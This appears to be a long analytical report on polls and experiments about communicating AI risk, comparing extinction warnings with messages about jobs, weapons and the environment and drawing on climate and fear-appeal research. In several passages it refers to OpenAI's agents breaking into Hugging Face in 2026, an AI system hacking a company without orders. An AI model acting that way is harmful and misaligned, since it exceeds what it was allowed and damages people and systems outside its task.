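Two other repeated questions had similar results. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% said so. The Straits Times reports that the share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 1,277 people in September, and if the August poll was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points.

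Opinion was turning against AI well before the summer. Quinnipiac's 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which collected its data in the spring. Fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time, with AI's harm to the political process third and its harm to the economy seventh, both above climate change.

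These results don't refute Engagious's findings, because its participants listened to a careful account of the break-in and then talked about it, while most of the public probably saw a few headlines. The break-in may also have made worried people more worried, but the Reuters/Ipsos result wouldn't show that because it only counts how many people agree. Quinnipiac's separate figure for people who are very concerned would be a better measure of that change, if the pollsters repeat the question. For now, there is no sign that the break-in persuaded a large number of doubters nationally.

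### Did worry about losing control fall from 67% to 36%?

The polls support Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that this worry has stayed near 60%, not the fall reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The Reuters/Ipsos results for 2025 and 2026 are similar to a figure from May 2023, when 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). The 2023 question was worded differently, so only the 2025 and 2026 results can show a trend.

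The 67% may come from a different question. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67% said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Government Technology gives figures that match this poll, including 58% who feared that AI could risk the future of humankind. The 58% appears to describe all adults, which would explain why it is slightly lower than the figure for voters. So the same survey could be the source of both the 67% and a figure near 60%. The question about uncontrollable consequences is broader, since someone could expect uncontrollable job losses without fearing for humanity.

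The origin of the 36% is less clear. It matches the share who told Reuters/Ipsos in August 2026 that AI was having a negative impact on society, and comparing that number with the 67% would wrongly suggest that concern had collapsed. The match may be a coincidence, because those two polls were one year apart rather than two and the post credits its figures to the Seismic Foundation. No published poll appears to show agreement with one question falling from 67% to 36%, so the claimed fall is not reliable evidence that extinction warnings have backfired.

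### Human misuse, autonomous AI and party

When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that in a mid-September poll, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it. These results favour starting with catastrophic-risk messages that have a human villain. The 52% may also worry about autonomous AI, because Quinnipiac made them choose between the two.

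The Hugging Face story may persuade people partly because many already expect AI to hack computers and only have to accept that it might do so without orders. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That is more than the 65% who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

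Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether AI endangers humanity than on how large the danger is. In the Politico poll, where Public First sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high. Common Dreams (2026) reports a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio in which 54% to 60% of Republicans, depending on the state, thought AI could eventually threaten human survival. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, ran that poll with Data for Progress, but the result is close to Politico's.

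Conservatives could reject Engagious's first script without rejecting its conclusion. Many Republicans already think AI could be a threat to humanity, but they may consider a warning from Sam Altman a poor reason to think so.

The parties differ more clearly on how fast AI should develop. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, those on the left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while those on the right were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. Overall, 48% wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options instead of two, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

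## Why extinction messages put off some audiences

Backlash, in the strict sense, is a shift against the message. Campaigners often use the word when people respond badly to a warning that AI could end humanity, but they may only mean that people didn't believe the warning, cared more about other problems or distrusted the speaker. No published experiment appears to have found that an extinction message lowered average support for regulating AI.

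| Reaction | What someone might say | Observed for AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disbelief | "AI isn't going to wipe us out." | Yes, in survey comments |
| Other priorities | "Climate change is more urgent." | Yes, in survey comments and polls |
| Distrust of the speaker | "He's only trying to help his company." | Yes, in focus groups and commentary |
| Backlash | "I was in favour of AI rules until I read that." | Not as an average effect |

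Campaigners can offer better evidence to people who don't believe the warning, and find another speaker for people who distrust chief executives. But if the message itself reduces support, they need a different one.

### People who rejected the 2023 statement

The most detailed record of people's objections dates from 2023, after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. A Rethink Priorities survey found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The organisation then showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one.

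| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer people rejected the risk outright than preferred other causes. People often mentioned climate change, although the sentence doesn't. Only about 80 people, or 7% of the whole sample, disagreed with the sentence and wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Others may have doubted the risk without saying so, and the researchers didn't sort the comments of people who agreed or were neutral.

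Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of people below the median age of 30 cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but Rethink Priorities treat it as exploratory. Older people were somewhat more likely to reject the idea of extinction outright.

Many comments assumed that a danger AI didn't yet pose was nothing to worry about. One person pointed out that Siri couldn't take dictation reliably. Others thought that a program could only do what a human told it to, a view that is harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The objection that climate change is more urgent has held up better.

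Answering these objections might not change many minds, because people don't always know why they hold a view. Someone who dislikes the sentence's alarming tone may write about climate change instead, because that seems a more respectable reason.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The sentence itself may have prompted some of the comments about other priorities, because it calls for making AI risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Some readers may take this to mean that the three are equally serious, and others only that AI is also a large risk. Readers who think AI is less serious than the other two can still want governments to act. The person who wrote "It's not nuclear war bad", for example, could still be quite concerned about AI.

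Rethink Priorities suggest that such comparisons might provoke backlash, either because people care deeply about the other causes or because they don't find the comparison credible. They add that their data don't show this. Everyone in the survey read the same sentence, so the survey couldn't isolate the comparison's effect. The comparison may even help, by making clear that the warning is about survival rather than lost jobs.

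An experiment could show half the participants the full sentence and the other half a version without the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, then ask everyone about a specific AI law. Fewer people might agree with the full sentence, while support for the law might be the same in both groups. The comparison would then make it harder to collect signatures for the sentence, but wouldn't hurt a campaign for the law.

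### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to engage the public. They call their use of the theories behind these reasons "inferential" because the supporting research is about other subjects.

One reason is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their self-esteem and holding more tightly to their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect most people to notice a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it. They suspect that AI safety campaigners misjudge the public because campaigners are unusually able to engage with such messages.

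But the theory doesn't clearly predict that people will reject the warning. Someone who already distrusts technology companies might become more committed to that view and want stricter rules. The 2023 comments don't fit the theory well, since many people responded to a warning about extinction by naming other ways huge numbers of people could die. One commenter thought that environmental change "will make us extinct way way sooner". An unconscious defence might not show up in written comments, but in Johanna's experiment a frightening article about AI catastrophe raised support for a federal regulator.

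Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system's score on some measure doubles every six months. After five years it has doubled ten times, so it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times its starting value. Someone who expects the score to rise by the same amount every six months as it did in the first six would predict only 11 times the starting value. Trippenbach and colleagues think this error makes forecasts of rapid AI progress, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic.

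The comments saying that AI wasn't a threat yet are consistent with this, but people can doubt rapid progress without getting the arithmetic wrong. For example, one person wrote a paper on the dangers of AI in 1984 and was still waiting for the disaster 39 years later. The error is also common among highly educated people who know about it, so it explains little about why some people accept the warning and others don't.

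The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nobody has any experience of an AI takeover to relate a warning to. They consider a possible counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which they say changed opinion on nuclear weapons although no full nuclear war had happened. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima from school and that many had lived through the Second World War. This is reasonable, but if people can relate to something they learned at school, they can also relate to a news story about AI agents breaking into a company.

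Research on climate change gives this explanation some support. About 40% of Americans report that climate change has little or no impact on their communities, and people may fail to act on a problem that seems irrelevant to them (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, 2025). *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. An exercise that made climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, the largest gain of the 11.

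The same exercise appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious task. This may be partly because the exercise was one of the longer interventions and left people with less patience for the task. Even so, the result suggests that making a danger feel close may not lead people to do more about it.

### Belief in a just world

Some people believe that the world is basically fair and people get what they deserve. A disaster that kills the innocent contradicts this belief. Feinberg and Willer proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that people protect the belief by denying the disaster, and tested the idea in two small experiments on climate change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes both experiments.

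In one experiment, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, answered questions about how just they thought the world was. They then read an article that began with facts about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions. The apocalyptic version made readers more sceptical about global warming, particularly those who strongly believed the world was just. The version with solutions made people with that belief less sceptical.

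In the other experiment, half of 45 volunteers unscrambled phrases such as "prevails justice always", which were meant to make them think of the world as just. Everyone then watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. The volunteers who unscrambled the phrases about justice were more sceptical about global warming afterwards and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

Everyone watched the video and only the phrases differed, so the result doesn't show that the video caused backlash. Each group also had only about 22 people, so a difference had to reach almost 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which would be a remarkably large effect for a few scrambled phrases.

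Willer and Feinberg returned to the question with other researchers in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They call the original studies underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to give reliable results, and propose replications with 6,860. They say both of the 2011 articles were dire, and the difference was whether the problem seemed solvable. If the original effect is real, campaigners may be able to describe a catastrophe without provoking denial as long as they also offer a way to prevent it.

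Later work gives reason to be cautious about early climate studies in general. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg and Willer, ran five replications of three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that they persuaded people. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

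*Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* adds that researchers rarely repeat framing studies in this field. As an example, it cites an influential experiment, with only 41 students, on the related idea that people resist environmental warnings to defend the existing social order.

None of this shows whether belief in a just world affects how people respond to AI warnings. If it does, extinction messages should do worst among people who hold the belief strongly, and adding a solution should help most with them. The results for Johanna's hopeful and frightening articles were too close to show whether a solution helps.

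### Helplessness and pressure

A frightening message may also fail because people think nothing they do will help. This explanation has better evidence than the others, although that evidence is also about climate change. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans, then gave them chances to act, such as signing a petition, donating to an environmental group or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to their representative.

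The most consistently effective intervention described successful campaigns and said that taking part could make people happier and more connected to others. Compared with a control group, it raised an index of public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. The public advocacy index covered newsletter sign-ups, sharing a video, and promises to talk about climate change or join a march. Follow-up experiments suggested that both parts of the message contributed, though the belief that collective action works seemed to matter more.

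An intervention that combined frightening predictions with material on injustice and possible solutions was less effective than the best of the 17 tested. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Vlasceanu, a senior author of the study, says she had long assumed people needed scaring into action, but that scaring them doesn't work for collective action. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because the frightening text differed from the most effective one in many ways besides fear, and it may still have had some effect.

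The gains also varied by action. A text presenting environmental protection as patriotic was the most effective at getting people to write to their representatives. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the control group's rate from 41% to about 47%. A text about keeping American nature pure and sacred raised donations the most. Only a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later, too few to tell whether any of the effects lasted.

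The winning climate message would be harder to adapt for AI. It could cite activists who had helped pass a major law, but campaigns to control powerful AI have fewer victories to describe. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" implies that nobody should build it, but gives ordinary readers no role in preventing that. A message might do better if it added a specific demand and an example of citizens defeating a technology company, such as the Dutch campaign against Meta's data centre.

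People may also resist a message because they feel pushed around, which psychologists call reactance. If so, they should respond worse to orders and guilt than to a message that leaves the choice to them. In the American trial, a text about the country's shared responsibility for emissions had no significant effect on advocacy, according to The Stanford Daily. Strong reactance would have made people less willing to act, so this result is mild evidence against it.

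In the 63-country trial, an appeal to join others in working on climate change made people who barely believed in it less willing to share information about it. Vlasceanu and colleagues didn't test whether pressure was the reason. Sceptics may not want to help solve a problem they think is imaginary.

### How often frightening messages backfire

Research on health warnings and similar messages suggests that fear doesn't usually drive people away. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covered 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would be about 7 points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger,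 and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired.

Many of those messages had an advantage over an extinction warning because people could reduce their own risk, as smokers can by quitting. Giving up chatbots wouldn't protect someone from extinction caused by AI. Still, the meta-analysis makes it hard to argue that fear by itself turns people against a message.

Alexander Coppock came to a similar conclusion about political persuasion in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). In the survey experiments he examined, information tended to move people on both sides of an issue by similar, small amounts in the direction it supported. These results fit his earlier experiments with Guess.

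One intervention in the 63-country trial, which aimed to make people feel bad about climate change, may be an exception. It increased the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention. But it appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. A campaigner who chose the message people shared most would therefore have picked one that may have reduced policy support among doubters.

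The loss of support is less certain than the rise in sharing. It comes from a statistical model that had to estimate what people in the intervention groups believed beforehand, because nobody had asked them. None of the 11 interventions detectably reduced support for climate policy on average.

The exception could matter more for AI than for climate change. Average belief in climate change was nearly 86 out of 100, so doubters were a minority. Doubters may be the majority for AI extinction, since only 27% of voters in the poll Jain describes thought it likely. But many of them have probably never thought much about it, while climate sceptics have had decades to become attached to their position. An AI experiment could test whether doubters respond in the same way by measuring people's beliefs before showing them a frightening message.

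### Distrust of the companies' warnings

Many people have reason to discount a warning from the head of an AI company before they consider what it says. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this distrust to a wider grievance. They argue that people who are struggling see AI as part of a system that already works against them, and so have little trust in the people running it. A focus group participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only dollar signs.

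This distrust can also help campaigners. A voter who thinks AI companies are careless with safety may ignore Sam Altman's warnings and still want the government to control his company, much like the conservatives in Engagious's first dial tests.

Critics suspect AI companies of two motives for warning about extinction. One is advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. People who suspect advertising will probably doubt that the danger exists, while those who suspect capture can believe in the danger but may oppose any rule the companies support.

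A columnist for the conservative website PJ Media, writing shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, accuses Elon Musk of calling for an AI slowdown to hold back competitors. The columnist also mocks the idea that predicting doom helps sell AI, suggesting that Harvard Business School teach AI executives' warnings as a lesson in how not to market a product. The columnist calls the fear of AI a moral panic, compares it with the Salem witch trials and pandemic lockdowns, and praises President Trump for dismissing it as a "hoax".

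The column shows that this objection exists, but not how many conservatives share it or whether a warning turned any of them against regulation. Its author thinks the warnings are working and complains that too many Americans believe them. As evidence of a sudden change, the column compares Politico's poll on AI destroying humanity with a December 2025 poll about data centres, but the questions are too different to show a trend.

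Even this columnist thinks some AI rules are necessary, for example that a chatbot shouldn't tell a troubled girl how to harm herself. A campaigner could probably start a conversation with such a reader about child safety, but the reader might not support slowing the development of powerful AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested the same extinction warning with different speakers. Researchers could attribute one paragraph to a chief executive, an independent scientist or an employee who had resigned, then ask readers whether they think the danger is real and whether they support a particular law. If the executive's version lowered belief in the danger, a likely cause would be that readers suspected the warning was advertising. If it lowered only support for the law, the better explanation would be that they suspected the company of seeking regulation that serves its own interests.

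Changing the argument for each party may help less than campaigners hope. Voelkel and colleagues found that the persuasiveness of climate messages varied little between parties, even though some theories predict large differences. The text about pure and sacred nature in the 17-intervention trial appealed to values that American conservatives endorse more than liberals do. It raised scores by 7 points among Republicans, but by 6 points in the whole sample, on an index of donations and promises to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels.

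## Why the studies rank the same messages differently

Extinction messages came last in both the American and the British rankings, yet extinction headlines raised concern in the Zurich experiments. Jobs messages came first in the United States but scored only 58 out of 100 in Britain. Messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction, although both warn of mass death. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared messages with different things and used different questions afterwards.

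| Study | Date | Country and sample | Message | Compared with | Outcome | Extinction or catastrophe | Practical harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoes and Gilardi | February to June 2024 | US and UK, 10,800 | Five headlines with opening texts | No headlines | Beliefs about AI's harms | Raised belief that AI could cause existential risks by about 6% of a five-point scale | Seemed likelier than extinction in every group |
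| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | US, 1,063 | One sentence | Other sentences | Most and least compelling | Last of six themes | Jobs first, children second |
| Social Change Lab | March 2026 | UK, 3,467 | A text about one harm | Ten other texts | Willingness to act; real petition | Last of 11 (score 14) | Environment first (100); jobs 58 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Published 2025 | US, 2,142 | One paragraph | No text | Policy support | Not tested | Energy use: +5 points on a 200-point scale |
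| Battiston and colleagues | October to November 2024 | US, Germany and Italy, 11,418 | Short speech | No speech | Demand for political intervention | Not tested | Jobs: +6.7 percentage points |
| Johanna | 2023 | US, 1,200 | Full article | Control group | Risk ratings; policy support | Raised both | Not tested |
| Wilson | 2023 or later | US, 100 | About three minutes' reading | Three similar texts | Self-reported change | 79% said they were more concerned | Not tested |
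| Engagious | July to August 2026 | US focus groups, size unpublished | Long script | An earlier script | Dial reactions and discussion | Plausible after a real example | Used to open the script |

Only Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Social Change Lab gave people separate messages about extinction and practical harms, and each measured a different outcome.

### Last place and a positive effect

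The American ranking compared extinction messages with other messages, while the Zurich experiments compared extinction headlines with no headlines. The two results don't conflict, because an extinction message can come last in the ranking and still work better than no message.

The British score of 14 is also compatible with the Zurich result, because the score measures willingness to act, while the Zurich headlines changed a belief about what AI can do.

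Johanna's articles are a harder case because they raised support for a federal regulator. They were much longer than the American sentences, explained how a catastrophe might happen, and covered misuse as well as loss of control. Any of these differences could have helped. But the experiment didn't test articles about jobs or power bills, and those might have raised support even more.

### Jobs in the United States and Britain

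Jobs may have ranked higher in Britain than its score of 58 suggests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives scores for only four of the 11 arguments, and jobs came second among those four. If none of the other seven scored higher, jobs came second overall. The American test had no message about the environment, so it didn't compare jobs with the argument that won in Britain.

The rankings may also differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Americans chose between sentences, while the British trial measured willingness to act, and people who act on political issues may not share the average person's worries. In their five-country survey, which included Britain, Trippenbach and colleagues sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude and identified two as especially easy to mobilise. The "World Guardians" often sign petitions, worry more than average about climate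 change and feel that their own jobs are fairly safe. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" often protest and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost all of their work. An environmental argument would probably have an advantage with the World Guardians, and a jobs argument with the Tech-Positive Urbanites. The British result could therefore depend partly on which of these groups was more common in the sample.

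The country where a study was run could matter too. Battiston and colleagues tested a speech about job losses that had a much larger effect in Italy than in Germany, so the same jobs message may work differently in Britain than in the United States.

The two tests were also five months apart. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the number of American community groups fighting data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, to over 800. An environmental message might now do well in an American ranking.

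The studies differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Researchers could separate the effect of country from the effect of the outcome measured by testing the same messages, including some about the environment, in both countries in the same week. In each country, half the participants would rank the messages, and the other half would each read one message and then receive a petition.

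### Weapons and extinction

"Weapons" meant different things in different tests. The American ranking had a theme on weapons of mass destruction, and the story that did best in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was about an AI-designed nerve agent. In Social Change Lab research reported by Transformer, the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat was autonomous weapons, which can select targets without a human.

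Two different issues therefore ranked first in Social Change Lab's results, since the environment came first for willingness to act. Transformer mentioned the weapons finding in its coverage of a February 2026 march, but the trial took place in March, so the results may come from different groups of people. Still, they suggest that the issue that makes AI seem most threatening may not be the one that makes people most willing to act.

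The 63-country climate trial is a clearer example. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), its messages about dire consequences increased sharing the most but led to less tree planting across the whole sample than sending no message.

Weapons messages may have placed above extinction messages in the American ranking because they involve a human villain. That would fit the Quinnipiac poll in which more people worried about misuse than about autonomous AI. Weapons messages also require readers to accept fewer unfamiliar ideas. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that films have made an AI takeover seem like something from a supervillain story. The wording of the three extinction sentences could also explain their lower rank.

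The existing tests can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so with four versions of a story about an AI-designed nerve agent. A terrorist releases it in two versions, and an AI system releases it without orders in the other two. In each pair, one version has a single victim and the other has everyone on Earth die. If the terrorist versions raised support for AI rules more, whatever the number of victims, the human villain would be a good explanation for why weapons messages do better. If the single-victim versions raised support more, whoever released the agent, vividness would be the better explanation.

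### When the favourite message changes the fewest minds

An invented example shows how the message that does best can depend on whether researchers measure ratings, policy support or signatures. Suppose a proposed law would require companies to test AI systems before release. Researchers randomly divide 3,000 people into three groups of 1,000. One group reads nothing, the second reads that untested chatbots have harmed children, and the third reads that untested AI could end humanity. In each group, 700 people already support the law, mostly because they worry about children.

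Readers rate their message's persuasiveness from 0 to 10. The 700 supporters give the child-safety message a 9 and the other 300 give it a 5, so its average is

(700 × 9 + 300 × 5) / 1,000 = 7.8.

But nearly all of them had heard the argument before, and only 10 of the 300 change their minds.

The 700 supporters find the extinction message far-fetched and give it a 4. It is new to many of the other 300, though, and 60 of them change their minds. Those 60 give it an 8 and the remaining 240 give it a 3, so its average is

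(700 × 4 + 60 × 8 + 240 × 3) / 1,000 = 4.0.

The extinction message therefore has by far the lower rating but six times the effect on support for the law.

Now the researchers offer everyone a real petition for the law. In the group that read nothing, 100 people sign, or one in seven of the law's supporters. The extinction message created 60 new supporters, who sign at the same rate, bringing the total to about 109. The child-safety message created only 10 new supporters, but it made the existing ones angrier, and 150 people sign.

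| | No message | Child safety | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating (0–10) | – | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Support the law | 700 | 710 | 760 |
| Sign the petition | 100 | 150 | 109 |

In this example, a campaign should use the extinction message to win a referendum on the law but the child-safety message to collect signatures. The message with the higher ratings is also the better one for the petition, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the child-safety message had not made supporters angrier, the extinction message would have brought in more signatures too.

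Messages may seldom rank differently on support than on signatures. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This supports asking about attitudes when researchers can't measure behaviour. But there are exceptions, such as Social Change Lab's protest trial, in which only one of the five texts changed what people did.

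### Do ratings predict effects?

Ratings of persuasiveness appear to be a poor guide to which of two messages will persuade more people. Daniel O'Keefe's *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness* (2018) compared 151 pairs of messages with measures of both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message rated more persuasive had the larger effect in 58% of the pairs, while guessing would be right about half the time. If the pairs are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could be between about 50% and 66%.

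This is compatible with the positive correlation between ratings and attitudes in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. In the invented example, supporters of the law gave higher ratings than opponents did in both groups of readers, but the message with the higher average rating still changed fewer minds.

O'Keefe's 58% isn't the probability that the American ranking is right about jobs and extinction. The gap between the top and bottom themes may be larger than the gap between the messages in many of his pairs, and a larger gap ought to be a better guide. But MaxDiff scores are also judgements about messages, so they could be wrong for the same reason.

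In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and a large sample of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and even highly experienced practitioners were not much better. People who have spent years explaining AI risk should therefore be wary of their own confidence about which messages work, as should communications specialists who are sure that nobody wants to hear about extinction.

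People don't reliably predict their own reactions either. Before the Facebook trial of climate messages by Shreedhar and colleagues, people said that "gentle and polite" messages would motivate them. But LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that urgent instructions with pictures of climate damage drew the strongest response. The trial measured clicks on links about climate events, which take very little effort, so it doesn't show that an urgent message would bring more people to a march.

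Experiments can identify the better message, but their findings may not hold later. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. They tested 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements were meaningfully more persuasive than others, though the differences were small. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ones would work, and how well they predicted this depended on the context.

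The claim that practical harms persuade better than extinction could likewise be true in some months and countries but not in others. Hewitt and colleagues could analyse every experiment in the archive, including the disappointing ones. Nobody can do that for AI messages, and AI campaign groups may have run tests that they never published. If they tend to publish the tests with clear winners, the public record will make the differences between messages look larger than they are.

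### How far to trust each study

The Zurich experiments are the easiest to check, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered them and published the data and code. Brodeur and colleagues also preregistered their study. Both studies provide stronger evidence about beliefs and policy views than about action.

Social Change Lab's trial included a real petition, so it comes closer to measuring what campaigners want to know. It was also preregistered, but readers would still need to see the extinction text to judge whether it was any good. Trippenbach and colleagues do print their eighteen messages, so readers can judge the wording.

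Engagious and Wilson, who had no control groups, offer the weakest evidence of an effect.

The people who ran these tests had different interests in the results. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued against extinction messages, but they also say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. Their conclusion goes against their own experience, which is some reason to trust their motives.

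Social Change Lab also had views on anger before its trial. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed five ingredients of a successful movement and called anger the most obvious one. Its trial then found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The lab may have been right both times, but when a finding matches what the researchers already believed, someone else should test it again. In its funding proposal, the lab promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations and brief five major funders. Nadel wanted "actionable evidence", which gives the lab a reason to prefer a result in which one message clearly does best, whichever message that is.

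Engagious names no sponsor, but its summary sounds sympathetic to regulation. It describes the technology optimists' script as full of "weak arguments" and presents the case for government action as a response to companies that don't take safety seriously. Wilson wants a mass movement on AI safety and wrote both the texts he tested and the questions he used to test them. Nate Soares co-wrote the survey of the audience at his own book talk.

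In each of these cases, the researchers found support for an approach they already favoured. They needn't have been dishonest. Someone who believes that extinction warnings work once people understand them will naturally ask readers whether an explanation increased their concern, while someone who thinks the public wants to hear about everyday problems will ask people to choose between a sentence about jobs and one about extinction. Each design gives the researcher's preferred message a good chance of looking successful.

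Academic researchers have expectations too. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which favoured the result they expected, but they reported enough detail for readers to run a two-sided test. Social Change Lab could make its result much more useful by publishing the 11 texts and the number of people who signed after reading each.
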